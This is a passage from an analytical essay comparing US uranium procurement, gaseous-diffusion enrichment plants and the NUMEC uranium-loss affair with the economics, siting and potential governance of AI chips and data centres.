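|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 116 | $7.14 | 1.7 |
| 1950 | 323 | $9.11 | 5.9 |
| 1953 | 968 | $12.35 | 23.9 |
| 1955 | 2,125 | $12.25 | 52.1 |
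| 1957 | 7,505 | $10.49 | 157.4 |
| 1959 | 15,029 | $9.12 | 274.1 |
| 1961 | 17,646 | $8.50 | 299.8 |
| 1963 | 15,752 | $7.82 | 246.2 |
| 1965 | 11,240 | $8.00 | 179.8 |
| 1967 | 8,902 | $8.00 | 142.4 |
| 1969 | 7,124 | $6.99 | 99.6 |
| 1971 | 1,295 | $5.54 | 14.3 |

Annual purchases grew about 150-fold between 1948 and 1961. The price rose to a peak in 1953, then fell by almost a third while output was still climbing, as miners found bigger deposits and companies built larger mills. Over the whole programme, the Commission bought about 174,000 tons of domestic oxide for $2.98 billion. Besides the price guarantees, miners had free geological surveys, new roads and a nearby buyer, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the growth.

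### Too much uranium

A guaranteed price with no limit on quantity is a good way to end a shortage, but the buyer can't easily stop when it has enough. In May 1956 the Commission was still worried that exploration would slow once its guarantees expired in 1962, so it promised to buy oxide at a flat $8 a pound until the end of 1966, up to 500 tons a year from any one mining property. Soon after, companies made large discoveries in Wyoming, and it became clear how much ore there was around Grants, New Mexico.

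The Commission had at first tried to attract as many miners as possible, but by October 1957 it no longer wanted production to grow. In November 1958 it withdrew part of its 1956 promise and said that between 1962 and 1966 it would buy only oxide from ore reserves that miners had developed by the date of the announcement. It then had to determine which reserves qualified. Owners of more than 2,500 properties asked for a share of the market, and the Commission gave 800 of them quotas that set how much each could sell. Mills could not make up for a shortfall at one mine with extra ore from another.

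The Commission still had more uranium than it needed, so in November 1962 it offered the mills a "stretch-out". A mill could wait until 1967 and 1968 to deliver some of the uranium due by 1966, and the Commission would buy an equal additional amount in 1969 and 1970. Eleven companies accepted. For oxide from a company's own mines in those last two years, the Commission paid 85% of allowable production costs plus $1.60 a pound, up to $6.70 a pound. A mill with costs of $5 a pound would receive $5.85 and make 85 cents, one with costs of $6 would make 70 cents, and one with costs above $6.70 would lose money. The last contracts expired on 31 December 1970.

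Producers had little choice but to accept changes like these. Private mills had paid one Utah company, which mined on Navajo land, for both the uranium and the vanadium in its ore, but they stopped paying for the vanadium in 1958. The company offered the ore to the Commission's own mill, which refused it. It then proposed to build its own mill, and the Commission objected. When it found another mill that would pay the full price, the Commission would not let it sell there. The company eventually sued and won part of its claim, after years of selling on terms it had not wanted.

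After May 1958, the Commission remained the only customer for uranium mainly because there were few nuclear power stations to buy fuel for, rather than because of the law. That month it began to allow mines and mills to sell uranium to licensed private buyers, at home and abroad, for peaceful uses, but nobody made such a sale until 1966. Existing contracts explain part of the delay, since they committed most of the mills' output to the Commission and required its approval for outside sales before April 1962. But from 1963 mills could sell any surplus to licensed buyers, and they still found none for three years.

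After the Atomic Energy Commission left the uranium market, the price rose from $6 a pound to about $41 in roughly three years, and the U.S. Congress held a hearing on the increase in 1976. By then electricity companies were competing for uranium, and no single buyer could have held the price down.

### Harm to miners

Uranium gives off radon, a radioactive gas, as it decays. In a poorly ventilated mine, the gas builds up and decays into solid particles that lodge in the lungs and can cause cancer. Scientists already knew that miners in the radon-rich mines of central Europe had high rates of lung cancer when the US Public Health Service began to study workers on the Plateau around 1950.

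Published advice gave the public little cause for alarm. The Ore.-Bin's 1954 guide told prospectors there was no known danger in handling samples of uranium minerals, and quoted the study's coordinator, Duncan Holaday, as saying that it took many years of exposure to do damage. Both statements could be true even if the mines were seriously hazardous, because lung cancer usually appears many years after a miner is first exposed. The Public Health Service eventually found several times as many lung cancer deaths among the miners as it would have expected among similar men. Many of those who died were Navajo.

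The Commission maintained that it had no authority over safety in private mines. The 1946 Act gave this position some support, since its licensing rules applied only once ore had left the ground. But the Commission could impose conditions on sellers without a licensing power, because they had no other customer. It already refused ore with too much lime and made large sellers prove how they had spent their development allowance, so it could presumably have required sellers to ventilate their mines too. Ventilation would have raised the cost of mining, and the Commission would probably have had to pay more for ore. The federal government set no binding limit on radon exposure in uranium mines until the late 1960s.

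Congress apologised to the miners in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 and offered $100,000 to those who had developed lung cancer or certain other lung diseases after enough exposure, or to their surviving families. The scheme lapsed in 2024, but Congress revived it in 2025 and extended it to people who worked in the industry as late as 1990.

The mills also left heaps of tailings, the radioactive sand that remains after processing, and builders in Grand Junction, Colorado, used some of it under and around houses. Congress began paying for repairs there in 1972, and in 1978 it set up a wider programme to clean up abandoned mill sites. The Commission's price of about $8 per pound of oxide had not included any of these costs.

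### Why AI chips are different

Cloud companies, AI developers and governments around the world already compete for AI chips, so a government that wanted to be the only customer would have to outbid everyone else or forbid them to buy. Outbidding them would be extremely expensive, and the higher price would encourage manufacturers to make more chips. If the government instead banned other purchases, its control over chips would come mainly from the ban rather than from its own purchases. The government would also have to buy the chips that other customers had wanted, or accept that manufacturers would make fewer.

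A more basic difference is that the Commission became the sole buyer to get more uranium. It gained control over miners as a result of creating their market. A government that wants to slow the growth of AI compute would have no reason to copy a programme that increased production 150-fold, although one that wants more chip factories on its own territory might.

Recent American policy has followed the second aim. In 2022 the Department of Energy bought uranium for a reserve that would supply power stations if the market failed. *US awards first domestic uranium concentrates contract in 40 years* (Arnoldi, 2022) reports that one supplier, enCore Energy, agreed to deliver 100,000 pounds at $70.50 a pound. At the peak of its buying, the Atomic Energy Commission bought about that much every day. In 2022 the government was one customer among many and paid a price that reflected what others would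 pay.

The closest modern equivalent to the Commission's circulars is a July 2025 agreement with MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California. The Department of Defense promised the company at least $110 a kilogram over ten years for its neodymium and praseodymium, metals used in strong magnets. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. The company still receives this support when it sells to private customers, so the government does not have to take or store the metal. The department also agreed to buy $400 million of the company's preferred shares, which made it the largest shareholder. As in the 1950s, the government bears the risk of low prices, but this guarantee covers one company rather than everyone who finds ore.

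In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel, an American chipmaker. It paid $8.9 billion, using grant money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid out. Intel manufactures chips in the United States but has only a small share of the AI chip market. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Its shares did not give it ownership of Intel's chips or any say in who bought them.

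## The enrichment plants of the 1950s and the AI data centres of the 2020s: electricity and capital

The uranium oxide that the Commission bought from the mills still contained only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enriching it took factories that covered dozens of acres and used more electricity than a large city. In the 1950s the federal government built two new ones, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio, and greatly expanded a third at Oak Ridge. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, now plans to build a campus of AI data centres at the Portsmouth site. The campus could draw about four times the combined capacity of the two coal-fired power stations that supplied the enrichment plant.

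### How gaseous diffusion works

The process uses uranium hexafluoride, the only suitable uranium compound that turns into a gas easily. Its molecules weigh 349 atomic mass units if they contain uranium-235 and 352 if they contain uranium-238. At the same temperature, the lighter molecules move faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043.

*The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (Jordan, 1967), a talk by the plant's superintendent, explains how engineers exploited this difference. A compressor drives the gas along a tube whose walls are full of holes about ten millionths of a millimetre wide. The holes have to be that small so that molecules hit the walls and not one another, because the difference in speed soon disappears when molecules collide. Half of the gas passes through the wall, comes out very slightly enriched, and goes on to the next stage. The other half returns to the previous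 stage.

Natural uranium contains about one atom of uranium-235 for every 140 of uranium-238, and 90% enriched uranium contains nine for every one, so the ratio has to rise about 1,260-fold. If every stage multiplied the ratio by the theoretical maximum of 1.0043, about 1,670 stages would be enough. Real stages fall short of the maximum, and Jordan puts the number at about 3,000.

Each stage had its own compressor, motor and cooler. Uranium hexafluoride corrodes most common metals and reacts with moisture in the air to form deposits that clog the barrier, so thousands of connected machines had to be almost perfectly airtight. Electricity made up 85–90% of a plant's operating costs, according to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), a study for the Department of Energy of how the Atomic Energy Commission chose its sites.

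### Separative work and the electricity it takes

A kilogram of enriched uranium is a poor measure of what a plant has done, since a kilogram at 90% takes far more effort than one at 4%. Engineers therefore assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, its share of uranium-235:

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters it:

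SWU = *P* *V*(*x*ₚ) + *W* *V*(*x*ᵥᵥ) − *F* *V*(*x*ᶠ).

Here *P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste (called "tails") and feed, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that material.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium (0.711%) and leaves 0.3% in the tails. All the uranium-235 that enters has to come out again, so the plant needs

*F* = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.25 kg

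of feed and produces 217.25 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, which gives

1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU.

If the plant does the job in two steps and stops first at 4.5%, a typical level for reactor fuel, it needs 21.4 kg of this material to make the final kilogram. Each kilogram of it takes 6.23 SWU. That comes to 133 SWU, or 69% of the total, so anyone who starts with reactor fuel has less than a third of the work left. The first step takes most of the work because the plant has to process ten times as much uranium as in the second.

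The encyclopedia article *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* puts the plant's capacity at 11.3 million SWU a year in 1984, and its power use before it closed in 2013 at about 3,000 megawatts. At that power, the plant would use 26.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly 2,300 kilowatt-hours per SWU. This estimate is approximate because the capacity and power figures come from different years.

At that rate, the kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 450,000 kilowatt-hours to enrich. If a weapon needs 25 kilograms, enriching its uranium takes about 11 million kilowatt-hours. A data centre drawing 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would use that much in 11 hours. Centrifuges later cut the electricity per SWU by more than 90%, which made enrichment plants much easier to hide.

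### Three plants and their power stations

Until 1950 all American diffusion capacity was at Oak Ridge. The Korean War began that June, less than a year after the first Soviet nuclear test. In October President Truman approved an expansion whose planners aimed to double production, and nine days later the Commission chose Paducah as the site. Truman approved another expansion in January 1952, which led to the Portsmouth plant.

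Both projects needed large numbers of workers. The Commission expected to have 12,000 construction workers at Paducah by October 1951, but a survey found only 600 rooms available nearby, so it had to supply prefabricated houses and dormitories. Repeated strikes over pay threatened the schedule, and the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, appealed to the unions in person. For the next plant, the planners looked for a place that could absorb 30,000 construction workers and 2,500 permanent staff.

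Jordan puts the cost of all the new plants, including three additions at Oak Ridge, at $1.9 billion. He estimates they would have cost nearly $6 billion, and another $400 million a year to run, if engineers had reused the wartime design. Jordan worked for Union Carbide, the contractor that had developed the improved equipment, so he had some reason to overstate the saving. But even a much smaller saving would have covered the cost of the research, which the government had funded since the 1940s.

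The enrichment plants also needed new power stations. For Paducah, the Commission first accepted an offer from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that already supplied Oak Ridge. Commissioner Thomas Murray voted against it because the second site was meant to keep production going if an enemy bombed the first, and he thought this would fail if both depended on the same power system. In May 1951 the Commission also signed a contract with Electric Energy, Inc., a group of private utilities that built a station seven miles away at Joppa, Illinois. The Commission kept negotiating with the TVA for a second station, which the TVA would fund.

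Private companies supplied the Portsmouth plant's electricity. Time reported that the plant would need more electricity than New York City used, and that supplying it had seemed too big a job for private industry until the Commission asked 15 utilities to work together. They formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) in October 1952 and built two coal-fired stations, Clifty Creek in Indiana, which OVEC rates at 1.3 gigawatts, and Kyger Creek in Ohio, at just under 1.1. OVEC says no private company had built larger ones before.

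### How large the two programmes are

People have often exaggerated how much electricity the bomb programme used. *Kilowatts to Kilotons* finds from the records that the lines into Oak Ridge could carry at most 310 megawatts in mid-1945. It therefore rejects as grossly wrong the well-known claim that Oak Ridge used some 14% of the country's electricity during the Second World War.

The figures for the 1950s are more plausible, although neither is an official statistic. American Heritage says that atomic energy facilities used 2.5% of US electricity in 1953. Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quoted in the reading notes *books/Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, puts the Commission's share at 6.7% by 1957. A rise of about that size makes sense because the Portsmouth plant and much of Paducah started up between those dates.

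US power stations now generate roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. If the planned campus at Portsmouth ran at its full 10 gigawatts all year, it would use 88 terawatt-hours, or 2% of that. To reach the share that Rhodes gives for the Commission, AI data centres would need about 34 gigawatts of constant power, equal to between three and four such campuses. National totals for data centres are a poor measure of how close AI is to this level, because they cover every kind of computing. In a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by WFTV, industry officials said that cloud services were still the main use of American data centres.

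AI already involves far more capital than the Atomic Energy Commission's plants did, though sources disagree about how much the Commission had invested. Rhodes says its plant and equipment grew from $1.4 billion in 1947 to almost $9 billion in 1955, more than the combined capital of General Motors, U.S. Steel, DuPont and several other large companies. Time, summarising the Commission's own tenth-anniversary report, gives $1.2 billion in 1947 and almost $7 billion a decade later. The lower figure is probably safer to use because it comes from the Commission, which owned the plants.

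The programme was still small relative to the economy. The diffusion plants cost $1.9 billion over about seven years. US output was then around $400 billion a year, so the plants took less than 0.1% of it. Time reports that the Commission's plants and laboratories cost $2 billion a year to run, which was about 0.4% of output.

The largest technology firms may spend as much as $1.8 trillion on AI in 2027, mostly on data centres, according to a forecast by UBS economists reported by WFTV. That would equal 5 to 6% of US output, but this percentage overstates AI's share of the American economy because some of the money goes to data centres in other countries and most of the chips are imported. Even if only half of the spending took place in the United States, it would be about six times the Atomic Energy Commission's annual running costs, with both measured as shares of US output.

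The two kinds of plant also differ in how their costs divide between electricity and capital. WVXU's *Sen. Moreno* (2026) reports that SB Energy says it will start with an 800-megawatt data centre costing $10 billion. If the company spreads that sum over five years and pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, its equipment and buildings would cost $2 billion a year and its electricity $350 million, about 15% of the total. Electricity's share would be smaller if the $10 billion doesn't include the chips.

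An enrichment plant needed cheap power. An AI company can pay well above the usual price and still make money, so it cares more about getting power quickly. Its ability to pay more is one reason people living near data centres worry about their electricity bills.

### Who pays if demand falls short

Congress paid for the enrichment plants, so taxpayers would lose the money if the country turned out not to need them. History Associates report that by 1953 the Commission had realised its production system as a whole was too big, and it later closed reactors and put one plutonium facility on standby. But there was another market for the diffusion plants' output, and Paducah enriched uranium for nuclear power stations from the 1960s, long before the government privatised the business.

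Private investors were to finance the power stations in Ohio and Indiana, and the federal government would buy the electricity. OVEC planned to raise $420 million by selling bonds and notes, which Time called one of the biggest private utility financings ever. Lenders had good reason to expect repayment because OVEC and its owners had signed power agreements with the Commission. The government carried much of the risk, since it would owe cancellation costs if it stopped taking the power early. The Commission preferred the Ohio Valley partly because local industry could buy surplus power, which would keep those costs down. It rejected North Dakota, whose senator had lobbied hard for a plant, partly because nobody there would have bought the unused electricity. The federal supply agreement with OVEC lasted until 2003.

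The campus now planned for the same area depends on a similar contract with a different customer. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres, and the AI company OpenAI will lease about 8 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). Nvidia will supply the computing hardware, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support, taking on some of the risk of the company's debts.

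In 1952 lenders relied on the US government, which could have paid whatever happened to the market for enriched uranium. Here they rely on OpenAI, the tenant, and Nvidia, which supports the landlord's credit. Both companies' income depends on demand for AI, so if that demand collapsed, they would get into difficulty together.

Governments are still involved in the financing. About $33 billion for the gas-fired power stations is Japanese funding under a US-Japan trade agreement, according to Associated Press' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). SB Energy has also promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines, and to accept an electricity tariff under which it pays for new power stations and lines whether or not it uses them. The tariff would protect other customers as long as SB Energy stays solvent. If the company failed with the lines half paid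 for, regulators would have to decide who covered the rest.

### Enrichment and AI on the same land in Ohio

The Portsmouth plant stands near the village of Piketon in Pike County, 22 miles from the city it is named after. The Department of Energy inherited the site from the Commission and is still cleaning up radioactive and other contamination there. In 2025 the department listed it among 16 federal sites where it might invite companies to build data centres. In March 2026 it announced a lease of land at Portsmouth to an affiliate of SB Energy (Department of Energy, 2026). The company also agreed to pay for a faster clean-up.

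| | Enrichment plant, 1950s | AI campus, as planned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the plant | Atomic Energy Commission | SB Energy |
| User | Atomic Energy Commission | OpenAI (about 8 of 10 GW) |
| Land | About 3,700 acres, bought or condemned | Leased federal land and over 1,000 acres of private land |
| Power supply | 2.4 GW, from coal | 10 GW, 9.2 GW of it from gas |
| Construction jobs | 30,000 at the peak | 35,000 over six years |
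| Permanent jobs | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The job figures on both sides are planning estimates. OpenAI's are higher than the Department of Energy's. In March, the department expected more than 10,000 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent ones.

The older project partly explains the resemblance. An SB Energy official told WVXU that the area's dense network of existing power lines was one of its attractions. The two projects also share a builder. The Commission hired Peter Kiewit Sons in 1952, and ENR names Kiewit as a contractor for the new campus.

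Owning the land gives the government much less control than the Commission had. The department has announced a land lease and has made no claim to the chips. As landlord, it could presumably set conditions, such as requiring the tenant to admit inspectors or report what hardware it installs, but a company that disliked them could build elsewhere. SB Energy seems able to do so almost next door. Forster reports that its permit applications describe several data centres around the federal site, on private land that the company has options to buy. In August 2026 it was unclear whether OpenAI's first data centres would be on federal land.

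In the 1950s a company could not escape federal control by building on private land, because Congress had banned private production plants everywhere. The Commission had power over Union Carbide at Paducah both because of that ban and because it owned the plant. To govern AI through leases, a government would need either a similar ban or an offer that private landowners couldn't match, such as faster permits or a ready power connection.

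### Local consent

For the wartime plants, the government took land first and dealt with objections afterwards. The Army moved about 400 farm families off the Oak Ridge site in 1942. The Commission was more careful, but sometimes only slightly. In late 1950 it decided to clear the town of Ellenton, South Carolina, for its Savannah River reactors, although several commissioners had objected to displacing more people.

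The new enrichment plants caused less upheaval. For the Paducah plant, the Commission considered only land the government already owned, mainly to save the six months that buying or condemning private land might take. The Paducah site was an old munitions works, and the Commission agreed to pay an estimated $26.5 million to move the Army's explosives production elsewhere.

For the third plant, the engineers recommended Cincinnati and the Commission's manager at Oak Ridge preferred Louisville. The Louisville site was two miles from a residential area and three from a country club. Local business and civic groups protested that the city had no spare workers and that its schools and hospitals were already overloaded, and the review committee dropped the site. In Cincinnati, building unions insisted on double pay for the second shift, which the Commission expected to add about $64 million to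 the cost. Portsmouth had been the weak third choice, but the area was poor, its unions agreed to settle most future disputes without striking, and most people there wanted the plant.

In 1952, opposition could keep a federal nuclear plant out of a town, at least when another town wanted it. Landowners at the chosen site had less say. By June 1953 the Commission had acquired about 2,700 acres through purchase and condemnation. The public was also slow to learn about the project. In July 1952 the Commission let Kiewit tell the unions that the work was for an atomic energy plant, but asked it not to announce the negotiations publicly. Secrecy continued after the plants opened. Work at Paducah was classified, and local people had little reason to ask questions because the plant was the region's largest employer and paid far more than other jobs nearby.

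Most data-centre developers acquire land by private agreement, though not all landowners sell willingly. Collins (2026), in *70% of Americans don't want data centers built nearby*, reports that eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation, has been used to obtain land for data-centre infrastructure.

Opposition to data centres is far more widespread than opposition to the enrichment plants was in the 1950s. WFTV reports an Associated Press poll in which about three-quarters of voters in the 2026 midterm elections said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In a survey that summer, about six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, supported limiting the number of new data centres. The chief worries were electricity prices and water. In March, days before the Piketon announcement, a group of rural Ohio residents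 filed a petition for a statewide vote on banning the largest data centres.

OpenAI says that the Piketon data centres will recirculate their cooling water and use about as much as an office building with a similar number of people. This promise does not cover the gas-fired power stations that will supply most of their electricity. The planners of the Paducah plant wanted a water source that could supply 75 cubic feet a second, or some 48 million gallons a day. OpenAI and SB Energy have each pledged $40 million to the communities around Piketon. Federal officials have kept promoting the project, and Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, came to Cincinnati in October to do so (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

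In November, Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress. WFTV reported that concern about data centres contributed to the Republican defeat, though its effect is hard to separate from that of voters' other complaints. Less than three weeks later, President Donald Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. He had not yet told his staff about the idea, and it was unclear how the government would enforce it. He advised American communities to bargain with the companies for lower bills, money for teachers or direct payments.

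Companies can threaten reluctant towns and states with building in another country. The tax would weaken that threat and make the companies more dependent on those towns and states. The Commission needed only one town to agree in 1952, but companies that plan to build at the rate UBS forecasts need many to agree.

The outgoing Senate, still under Republican control, passed a bipartisan bill that week to speed up permits for power stations and transmission lines. It would also make data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they require. The bill then went to the House.

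## Counting the material: the NUMEC losses and the tracking of AI chips

Private factories turned some of the uranium enriched at Portsmouth into reactor fuel, but the Atomic Energy Commission still owned it. In 1965 the Commission's staff discovered that one of these factories, in Apollo, Pennsylvania, was missing enough uranium-235 to make several bombs. Nobody has ever established where it went. AI chips are much easier to count than uranium, but they are easier to move, and people can use them from another country.

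### How a nuclear plant keeps its accounts

A plant that handles enriched uranium records what comes in and what goes out. From time to time the managers stop work, measure everything on the premises, and compare the result with the records:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a fuel factory begins the year with 500 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It receives 5,000 kilograms, ships 4,900, and measures 590 at the end of the year. According to its records, it should have 600 kilograms, so the inventory difference is 10 kilograms. The industry used to call this "material unaccounted for".

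The missing 10 kilograms may have an innocent explanation. Uranium passes through a fuel factory as gas, liquid, powder and scrap. Some sticks inside pipes and filters, and some leaves in waste water or on discarded gloves. To find out how much uranium-235 is in a drum of scrap, someone has to weigh the drum, take a sample and analyse it in a laboratory, and each step introduces a small error.

Assume, for illustration, a typical error of 0.3% in measuring receipts and shipments, which comes to 15 and 14.7 kilograms, and of 2 and 3 kilograms in measuring the opening and closing stocks. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error in the inventory difference is

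√(15² + 14.7² + 2² + 3²) ≈ 21.3 kg.

If the managers will accept a false alarm only one year in 20, they have to ignore any difference below about 35 kilograms, which is 1.645 times the typical error. If a thief took 25 kilograms, enough for a weapon, the inventory difference would exceed 35 kilograms only about 32% of the time, so the managers would usually miss the theft. They would have a 95% chance of noticing only if the thief took about 70 kilograms.

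Counting more often helps. If the plant takes stock every month, it handles a twelfth as much uranium between counts, the typical error falls to about 4 kilograms, and the alarm threshold falls to 6.6 kilograms. Anyone who took 25 kilograms at once would almost certainly set off the alarm. But a thief who took 2 kilograms a month would raise the chance of an alarm in any one month only from 5% to about 13%, and managers used to false alarms might dismiss it. The plant would also have to stop work twelve times a year for the counts.

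A faulty scale's errors, by contrast, don't cancel out. If the scale for incoming uranium reads 0.5% too high, the managers will record 25 kilograms a year that never arrived and will later appear to be missing.

Public ownership of the plant doesn't remove these difficulties. In 1980 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at federal plants for reprocessing spent fuel. It concluded that someone could steal enough material for a weapon without the safeguards detecting it.

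### The shortage at Apollo

Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had worked on the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, founded the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC, in 1957. Its Apollo plant began making reactor fuel in 1959 and also recovered uranium from scrap. NUMEC owned the plant, but much of the highly enriched uranium in it belonged to the Commission, which leased it to the company. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* brings together the declassified records of what happened to that uranium.

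The Commission's Oak Ridge office took a routine inventory of the leased uranium in early 1965 and found a large shortage. In November the Commission sent its accountants, who supervised a second count with help from independent laboratories. They concluded that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. They attributed 84 kilograms to known kinds of loss but could not explain the other 93.8. The shortage on one contract, for Westinghouse, was 61 kilograms, or 6% of the highly enriched uranium supplied for it.

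NUMEC had to pay for the uranium it lost. Shapiro told the commissioners in August 1965 that the company had paid up to $1 million for losses in earlier years. It also paid for the newly discovered shortage, although it later disputed the Commission's calculations. The Commission valued the 61 kilograms at $736,600, or about $12,000 a kilogram. At that price, the 25 kilograms of uranium needed for a bomb cost about $300,000, which is unlikely to have deterred a foreign government.

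In February 1966 the Commission's senior staff told the commissioners that the agency's accounting system relied on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate theft. Because the government owned the uranium, the Commission was entitled to payment for losses, which gave companies a reason to be careful. But NUMEC's payment did not help the Commission find out where the missing uranium was.

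Published totals for the loss differ, mainly because they cover different periods.

| Period covered | Uranium-235 missing | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the plant to late 1965 | 178 kg, of which 93.8 kg unexplained | Atomic Energy Commission, 1966 |
| To the end of 1966 | About 260 kg | General Accounting Office, 1967 |
| 1957 to 1968 | 269 kg | Department of Energy, 2001 |
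| Whole life of the plant, after dismantling | 337 kg | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

Mattson's collection contains all of these figures, but not the attribution of the 269 kilograms to the Department of Energy. That comes from *US Weapons-Grade Uranium Diverted to Israel*, a press release from the campaign group IRmep. The "200 pounds" in many accounts is the unexplained part of the 1965 shortage. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) say in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* that the unexplained loss was above 330 kilograms by 1968, but in Mattson's later collection it reaches that level only after the plant closed. The lower figure for 1968 is safer because it fits the auditors' total for 1966.

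The known shortage grew by about 80 kilograms between the late 1965 audit and the end of 1966, while the Commission was already watching the plant closely.

### Waste or theft

The shortage at the end of 1966 was about 1.2% of all the uranium-235 the plant had received. Unmeasured waste and a small bias in the measurements could add up to that much. In their 1967 report, the auditors found NUMEC's records too poor to show when or how the uranium had disappeared, though other data pointed to losses over several years. *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues, 1978) quotes that report. NUMEC blamed further processing losses. Shapiro told FBI agents in 1977 that, as far as he knew, no enriched uranium had ever been diverted from the plant.

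This explanation has some gaps. If the uranium had stuck to pipes and floors, workers should have recovered it when they took the plant apart, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still expected 337 kilograms to be missing afterwards. The missing uranium could have left earlier in waste that nobody measured properly. Gilinsky and Mattson also point out that, although other companies lost uranium, NUMEC's unexplained losses were a much larger share of what it processed.

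They believe that Israel took the uranium for its nuclear weapons programme. NUMEC had a joint venture with Israel's atomic energy commission and regularly shipped nuclear goods there, and the American authorities did not check these shipments. Security at the plant was lax. In September 1968 four Israelis visited, including Rafael Eitan, a senior intelligence officer. NUMEC told the Atomic Energy Commission, which had approved the visit, that the visitors had discussed plutonium-powered generators. The visit is suspicious, but it came three years after the Commission discovered the shortage.

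A former employee told the FBI in 1980 that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like canisters of highly enriched uranium onto a truck. He said he had also seen a shipping document that gave Israel as the destination. If he was right, this would be direct evidence of theft. But he was describing a night 15 years earlier, and the plant's later owner had since fired him.

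The strongest evidence is a set of environmental samples that the CIA took in Israel in 1968. Officials who later heard about the results said the samples contained uranium so highly enriched that it must have come from Portsmouth. Mattson puts the enrichment at 97.7%, a level that only Portsmouth produced, and only for the US Navy's reactors. If this is correct, it is hard to see how the uranium reached Israel legally. But Portsmouth supplied other makers of naval fuel besides NUMEC, so the samples alone would not show which factory lost the uranium. The CIA has not released the measurements, so outsiders can't check them.

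Officials who knew more about the evidence reached different conclusions. Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told nuclear regulators in 1976 that the CIA believed the uranium had ended up in Israel. After a CIA briefing the next year, a White House aide called the agency's case "persuasive, though not conclusive". Gilinsky, one of the regulators at the time, writes in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* that Israel was responsible beyond a reasonable doubt.

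The investigations began too late to settle the question. In February 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman told Congress that an FBI inquiry was not warranted because there was no evidence of a crime. FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but did not ask about the missing uranium. In 1968, at the CIA's request, the FBI looked into his Israeli contacts. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, suggested withdrawing Shapiro's security clearance, and closed the case in 1969 when the Commission decided to take no further action. Two years later, to end a dispute over the clearance, the commissioners found Shapiro a job at Westinghouse that did not require one.

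The attorney general did not order the FBI to investigate the disappearance itself until 1976, after Duckett's briefing. Gilinsky and Mattson say the Commission had earlier persuaded the FBI not to investigate, because publicity about missing bomb material could have harmed the Commission's plans for nuclear power. The government never charged Shapiro, who died in 2016.

Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to review the affair. In December 1978 the auditors reported that they could not say whether anyone had diverted uranium from the plant. FBI agents told them there was circumstantial evidence but no "substantive proof", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. The CIA and the FBI had refused to hand over their files. GAO's *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979) called these files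 vital to a complete investigation, but the auditors had no power to compel either agency to release them.

The records released since then confirm that the uranium was missing, that senior CIA officials thought Israel had it, and that nobody properly investigated a possible theft in the first ten years. They do not prove a theft. Diversion is a serious possibility, and the case for it would be much stronger if the CIA published its sample results.

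### Tighter safeguards

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of private nuclear plants. The older system had assumed that companies were honest and would pay for their losses. In 1977 the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, concluded that the agency had to write its rules as if a diversion could have occurred at Apollo, whatever had really happened there. Growing fear of terrorism was another reason for the change.

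Regulators also stopped relying on the accounts alone. Lee Gossick, the agency's executive director, told Congress that same year that the agency combined the accounts with physical security at the plants. Under current rules, a plant with large amounts of highly enriched uranium must monitor individual steps in its process closely enough to detect a sudden loss of 5 kilograms within days. This avoids the problem in the worked example, because the error at one step over a few days is far smaller than that for a whole plant over a year.

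In August 1977 the government started publishing inventory differences. The figures didn't match those Congress had received earlier, and GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) reports that the agencies attributed the mismatch mostly to refining and expanding their data. Even so, publication let outsiders see which plants had unusually large losses.

### Counting chips

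The same equation works for chips, but each term is a whole number, and chips do not evaporate or stick to pipes. If a data centre opens the year with 90,000 chips, receives 15,000 and ships out 5,000, it should have 100,000 at the end. Manufacturers give chips serial numbers, so an inspector can find out which chip is missing and who last had it.

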